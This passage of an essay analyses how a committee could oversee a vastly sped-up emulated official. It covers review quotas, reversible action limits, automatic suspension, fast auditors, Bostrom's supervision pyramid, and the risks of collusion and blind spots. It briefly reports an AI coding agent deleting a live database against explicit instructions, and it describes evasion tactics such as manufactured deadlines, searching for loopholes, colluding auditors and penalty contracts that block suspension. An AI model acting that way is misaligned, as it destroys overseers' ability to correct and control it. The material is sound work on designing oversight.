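Suppose the official registers 40 irreversible acts a day and the agency's staff can properly review five. The backlog grows by 35 a day, so 350 requests are waiting after ten days. The official could easily keep this up, because at one decision per subjective day it makes 90 decisions every calendar day.

If requests take effect automatically when the wait ends, seven out of eight will do so unread. Reviewers could try to get through all 40 by taking an eighth of the time on each, but hurried review tends to be lenient. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, cites evidence that patent examiners have fewer hours for each application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that review also gets worse when approval requests come too often or under time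 pressure. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), AI agents also quickly produce long, dense records that people must check.

More reviewers would help only for a while. In Naito's model, if the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the reviewers' capacity postpones overload by 2.6 years. Even a permanent 95% cut in the workload postpones it by only 11.4 years. The workload from a fast official might grow more suddenly. If engineers raised k from 5 to 90, the number of decisions could rise eighteenfold overnight.

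Naito therefore recommends limiting how much work comes in. In 2026 a major server for scientific preprints limited each person to two submissions a month. The agency could similarly limit its official to five irreversible requests a day. Naito's model uses assumed growth rates and covers systems open to anyone, such as patent offices and courts. A quota should be easier to enforce on a single official, provided that all copies of the official share one quota.

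The official might respond by packing twenty contracts into one request. Naito suggests weighting each submission by features anyone can count, such as the pages and claims in a patent application. The agency could weight each request by its number of pages, number of suppliers and value in pounds.

The agency could also refuse requests by default, so that nothing takes effect until a person approves it. The 350 unread requests would then do no irreversible harm, although the last one would wait 70 days for review. But delay can also be harmful. If the agency's insurance expires on Friday and nobody has read the renewal request by then, the agency is left uninsured. A dishonest official could create such deadlines by holding renewals until the last day, so the agency would have to require the official to submit them well in advance.

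### What waiting costs

In an emergency such as a failing dam, an 84-hour delay would remove most of the benefit of having a fast official.

Suppose delay causes 20 units of harm a year in emergencies that the official could have handled, and an abuse of the agency's powers would cause 100. If the delay rule always prevents such an abuse, it is worth having only when the chance of one without the rule is above 20% a year. Nobody has the evidence to estimate that chance for an emulated official, and whether the rule is worth having will differ between a flood agency and one that funds museums.

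Delay does much less harm when a decision isn't urgent. An official at k = 90 can use the 84 hours to look for mistakes, so the agency still benefits from 315 days of thought. The agency could also have the official write emergency plans in quiet periods for the committee to approve. When the river rises, the official could then act on an approved plan at once.

An exception for unforeseen emergencies would be riskier, because an official that can declare an emergency can avoid the delay whenever it likes. The agency could tie the exception to something the official doesn't control, such as a river gauge, and limit it to acts that respond to the flood. The exception would also need to expire. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) describes how the Roman Senate could appoint a dictator for up to six months in a crisis. Cincinnatus, the most famous, resigned after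 sixteen days. More recent emergency powers have tended to last longer and spread further than intended. An official at k = 90 would experience six months as 45 years, so its emergency powers should probably last only hours.

### Acting at once, within limits

The official could act immediately if the committee could undo the action. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes this for cyber defence, where a system may not have time to consult a person before isolating a computer that is leaking data. An accountable person defines in advance an "action envelope" of acts that the system may carry out at once and that the organisation can reverse soon enough to tolerate the consequences. The system needs approval for any other act, even if waiting means losing the chance to act.

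Ghanem gives the example of an AI coding agent that deleted a live database in 2025 despite an explicit instruction to leave the code alone. The data survived because the platform could restore it from a snapshot, and that ability mattered more than the instruction.

An official with this kind of authority might hire staff on probation, pay grants in monthly instalments and sign only contracts that the agency can cancel free of charge within two weeks. Suppliers would probably charge more for such contracts. They would also need to know that the agency could cancel, so that they didn't dismiss staff or sell equipment because of a provisional agreement.

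The committee can't always undo what other organisations have done in response. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that an organisation can control every AI agent in its own systems but not those run by other organisations. The committee might cancel an order within an hour and find that the supplier's software had already bought the materials from someone else.

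Salami tactics are a more serious problem. Suppose the official may spend up to £10,000 per decision without asking. If it makes one decision a day at k = 1, it could commit £70,000 between Monday meetings, and at k = 90 it could commit £6.3 million without breaking the rule. The agency therefore needs to limit the total the official can commit before the next review. A limit of £70,000 a week would be equally strict at any speed.

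A total doesn't help with acts that are reversible one at a time but not together. Suppose the agency keeps three copies of its records. If the official deletes one or two, the committee can replace them from a remaining copy. After the official deletes the third, nobody can restore any of them, though each deletion looked much like the one before.

Checking every combination of acts in advance isn't practical, since a week's 630 decisions contain 198,135 pairs and many more groups of three. The agency could instead look at the situation each act would leave behind. Before the official deletes anything, a program would check whether the committee could still restore last Monday's position within an agreed time and budget. It would permit the first deletion, and perhaps the second, but block the third. This works best for data and money. A program can't easily detect when a team has lost so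 many experienced people that hiring replacements won't restore it.

### Deciding the response in advance

The committee could also decide in advance which acts would automatically suspend the official. Software would cancel its power to sign as soon as it tried to move assets out of the agency, change the committee's rules or exceed its spending limit. The members could then meet at their own speed. Unlike the military tripwires discussed earlier, the suspension wouldn't depend on anyone deciding to respond.

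Automatic suspension could also deter the official. In the earlier example, the official went ahead despite expecting dismissal, because it could consolidate its position before the committee acted. If suspension prevents that, the official would do better to leave the contract alone.

The biggest practical problem is false alarms. Suppose the software wrongly suspends the official over one innocent decision in 1,000. An official that makes one decision a day would face a mistaken suspension about once every three years. At k = 90, it would make 90 decisions a day and face about 33 mistaken suspensions a year. If it also committed one real violation a year, and the software always caught it, only one alarm in 34 would be genuine. Members might soon reinstate the official without looking closely. A rival or disappointed supplier might also learn how to set off the alarm at a damaging moment.

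For these reasons, suspension is a better automatic response than dismissal. If a suspension is mistaken, the agency loses a few hours of work, and a human deputy can handle anything urgent. Engineers could pause the emulation in the meantime. If they left it running without its powers, it would have 22.5 subjective days to prepare its defence before an emergency meeting.

A list of forbidden acts will also have gaps, and a fast official can search for them thoroughly. If the list forbids transfers to foundations, the official might use a trust instead. Broader wording closes some gaps but causes more false alarms. The agency could instead list only what the official may do without approval, so that anything nobody thought of needs approval. This sends more requests to the reviewers, so the quota has to limit the queue.

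The threat also has to be credible. If the agency can't function without the official, everyone will expect the members to reinstate it within the hour. Staff could run the agency without it one day a month, to test the suspension and stay able to do the work themselves.

The official might make a threat of its own. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests that some digital minds may be able to commit themselves irrevocably and prove it to others, which would give a large advantage to whoever commits first. An official could sign a contract that makes the agency pay a ruinous penalty if anyone suspends that official. The committee would therefore need its rule in force before the official took office, and would need to make sure the official had no power to sign such a contract.

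### Auditors at the same speed

If the auditors also run at k = 90, the committee's slowness matters much less. An auditor that needs a subjective hour to examine a contract will finish in 40 seconds. It could have the power to freeze an act until the committee meets, but not to sign anything itself. A dishonest auditor could then obstruct the agency for a few hours but couldn't spend its money.

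*liberty by design up to speed version* makes a similar case for whole governments. It argues that new laws alone won't control an executive branch that uses superintelligent AI, so legislatures and courts will need AI to extend their own oversight, with humans still in charge.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes a design for organisations made up of emulations. Engineers first apply a new enhancement to a few emulations, and a panel of unenhanced ones checks whether it has corrupted their motives. The others receive it only if the panel is satisfied. Emulations that turn out to be corrupt get no further enhancements and can no longer take part in important decisions.

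A speed-up could go through the same process. If the official went straight from k = 5 to k = 90, a panel still at k = 5 would be 18 times slower than the mind it was judging. If the official sped up in five steps instead, each at most a doubling, and the panel caught up after each step, the panel would never be more than twice as slow.

Bostrom also describes a pyramid of supervisors, with one police agent for every two workers, one special police agent for every two police agents, and so on. An agency with 64 working copies would need 63 supervisors (32, then 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1), so supervision would roughly double the computing power needed. Supervisors could record everything their subordinates did, pause them, return them to an earlier state, and test them with fake invitations to join a conspiracy. A small number of humans would have ultimate control. Bostrom thinks such a structure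 might be stable even if each level were somewhat less intelligent than the level below it.

He compares this to a "North Korean labor camp" and suggests using only volunteers, who could withdraw at any time and would live in comfortable virtual surroundings. He is also unsure that it would work, because the tests may miss small flaws that build up over many enhancements, and every part added to the institution can also fail.

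Shulman designed joint monitoring teams for rival governments that want to enforce a treaty but don't trust each other. Each government contributes copies of its own trusted emulation, which run inside an open-source program that protects them from tampering. All the copies can inspect the incoming information, and any one of them can raise the alarm. Their messages must be short and public, which makes it hard to hide codes in them. Operators also regularly return the team to a saved state so that its members can't take secrets back to their own governments.

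In the agency, the governing party and the opposition could each choose a person to emulate, and copies of both would audit the official. Regularly resetting the auditors would also stop the official from slowly winning their trust. At k = 90, resetting them every subjective week would mean a reset roughly every two hours. But an auditor with no memory of last week's contract might not recognise this week's as the second in a series of small steps towards something larger. A permanent log would help, although each fresh copy would have to spend part of its week reading it.

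### Collusion and shared blind spots

Auditors who run as fast as the official could also conspire with it at that speed. Suppose there is a 20% chance that any given person, once emulated, would side with the official. If the agency emulates three people who decide independently, the chance that all three will side with it is 0.8%. If it makes three copies of one person, the chance is close to 20%, because the copies will probably make the same choice. Restricting messages between the copies might not help much, since each could guess what the others would do. Testing auditors with fake invitations to conspire offers some protection, because if most invitations are tests, accepting any invitation is dangerous.

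Honest auditors can still share the official's blind spots. Ghanem uses a model from software engineering to show how this weakens review. Suppose the official makes a harmful mistake in 10% of its decisions and an auditor misses 20% of mistakes. If their errors are independent, 2% of decisions will be harmful mistakes that the auditor misses. Now suppose that one decision in ten is hard for both of them. The official makes a mistake in 55% of the hard cases and 5% of the rest, and the auditor misses 65% of the mistakes in hard cases and 15% of the others. Their average error rates haven't changed, but 4.25% of decisions are now mistakes that get through, or about 27 a week instead of 13.

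Using different minds reduces the problem without removing it. Ghanem cites an experiment with AI-written programs in which a majority vote among five models gave less than half the improvement that independent errors would have produced. Other research found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. These studies are about mistakes by AI systems, not disloyalty among emulations. Ordinary software can check simple rules more independently. For example, a program can add up spending without relying on an auditor's assumptions, but it can't determine whether the spending limit is sensible.

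Someone also has to check the auditors. Each added layer of fast auditors needs checking too, and in Bostrom's pyramid that job eventually falls to slow humans. They can't review everything, but they could check a random sample of the decisions the auditors approved. Ghanem recommends that people form their own judgement before they see the machine's, because this makes them less likely to defer to it.

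Suppose human reviewers check five decisions a day, or 35 of the week's 630. If 10% of the decisions are bad, the sample has about a 97% chance of including at least one. If 1% are bad, the chance is about 30%. A single harmful contract has about a 6% chance of appearing in the sample. Sampling can therefore show that the auditors are often wrong, but it is a poor way to find a single fait accompli.

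Ghanem concludes that people don't need to approve every act, but should decide what the system is for, answer for its results and keep the power to stop it. The off switch should work from outside the system. If the order to suspend the official has to pass through its auditors, the committee will depend on the auditors' loyalty just when it has reason to doubt it.

### If the gap in ability lasts

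Rost argues that a lasting difference in ability would strain accountability even in a well-designed institution. In Rost's view, political theory has always assumed that people who govern and those they govern can understand each other's reasoning. Rost examines what happens when that assumption fails, using the case of a superintelligent authority with a limited mandate.

Accountability normally combines several checks, and one can be weak without weakening the others. A central bank's reasoning may be hard to follow, but legislators can question its governor, and politicians can appoint a new one. But if an authority is far more capable than its overseers, they can't follow its reasoning, judge its answers or be sure that their penalties will work. All the checks weaken together because each depends on the overseers being able to judge the authority's performance for themselves.

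Rost thinks better institutions could solve some of the problems. Several systems that check one another could prevent dependence on any single one, and independent reviewers could enforce the limits of a system's mandate. Two other problems would need new political theory: how to justify a decision to people who can't understand the reasons for it, and how people can meaningfully challenge an authority that far exceeds them. Standards taken from democratic theory give mixed results for existing institutions, and central banks do fairly well. Rost cites this in reply to the objection that such standards are bound to reject an authority of this kind.

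The argument applies only partly to the emulated official. Rost distinguishes reasoning that people can't see from reasoning that no human could follow. A sped-up human mind still thinks like a human, so a committee member with a full transcript could follow it. But replaying a week of the official's thoughts at human speed would take 630 days. Every check on the official needs some of the members' time, so the checks could still fail together. Fast auditors can keep up with the official, but the committee would have just as much trouble keeping up with the auditors.

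Limits on the official's authority may also weaken gradually. Rost expects legislatures to give a highly capable authority more to do because it has done well so far, and crises to speed this up. If the committee voted to double a £1 million spending limit after each good year, the limit would pass £1 billion after ten good years.

The official may also become harder to understand. In a four-year term at k = 90, it would live through 360 years, and nobody knows how a human mind would change over that time. The agency could restart it from its original saved state every month, or every seven and a half subjective years. Restarting would keep the official close to the person people had chosen to trust, but would erase whatever it had learned in office.
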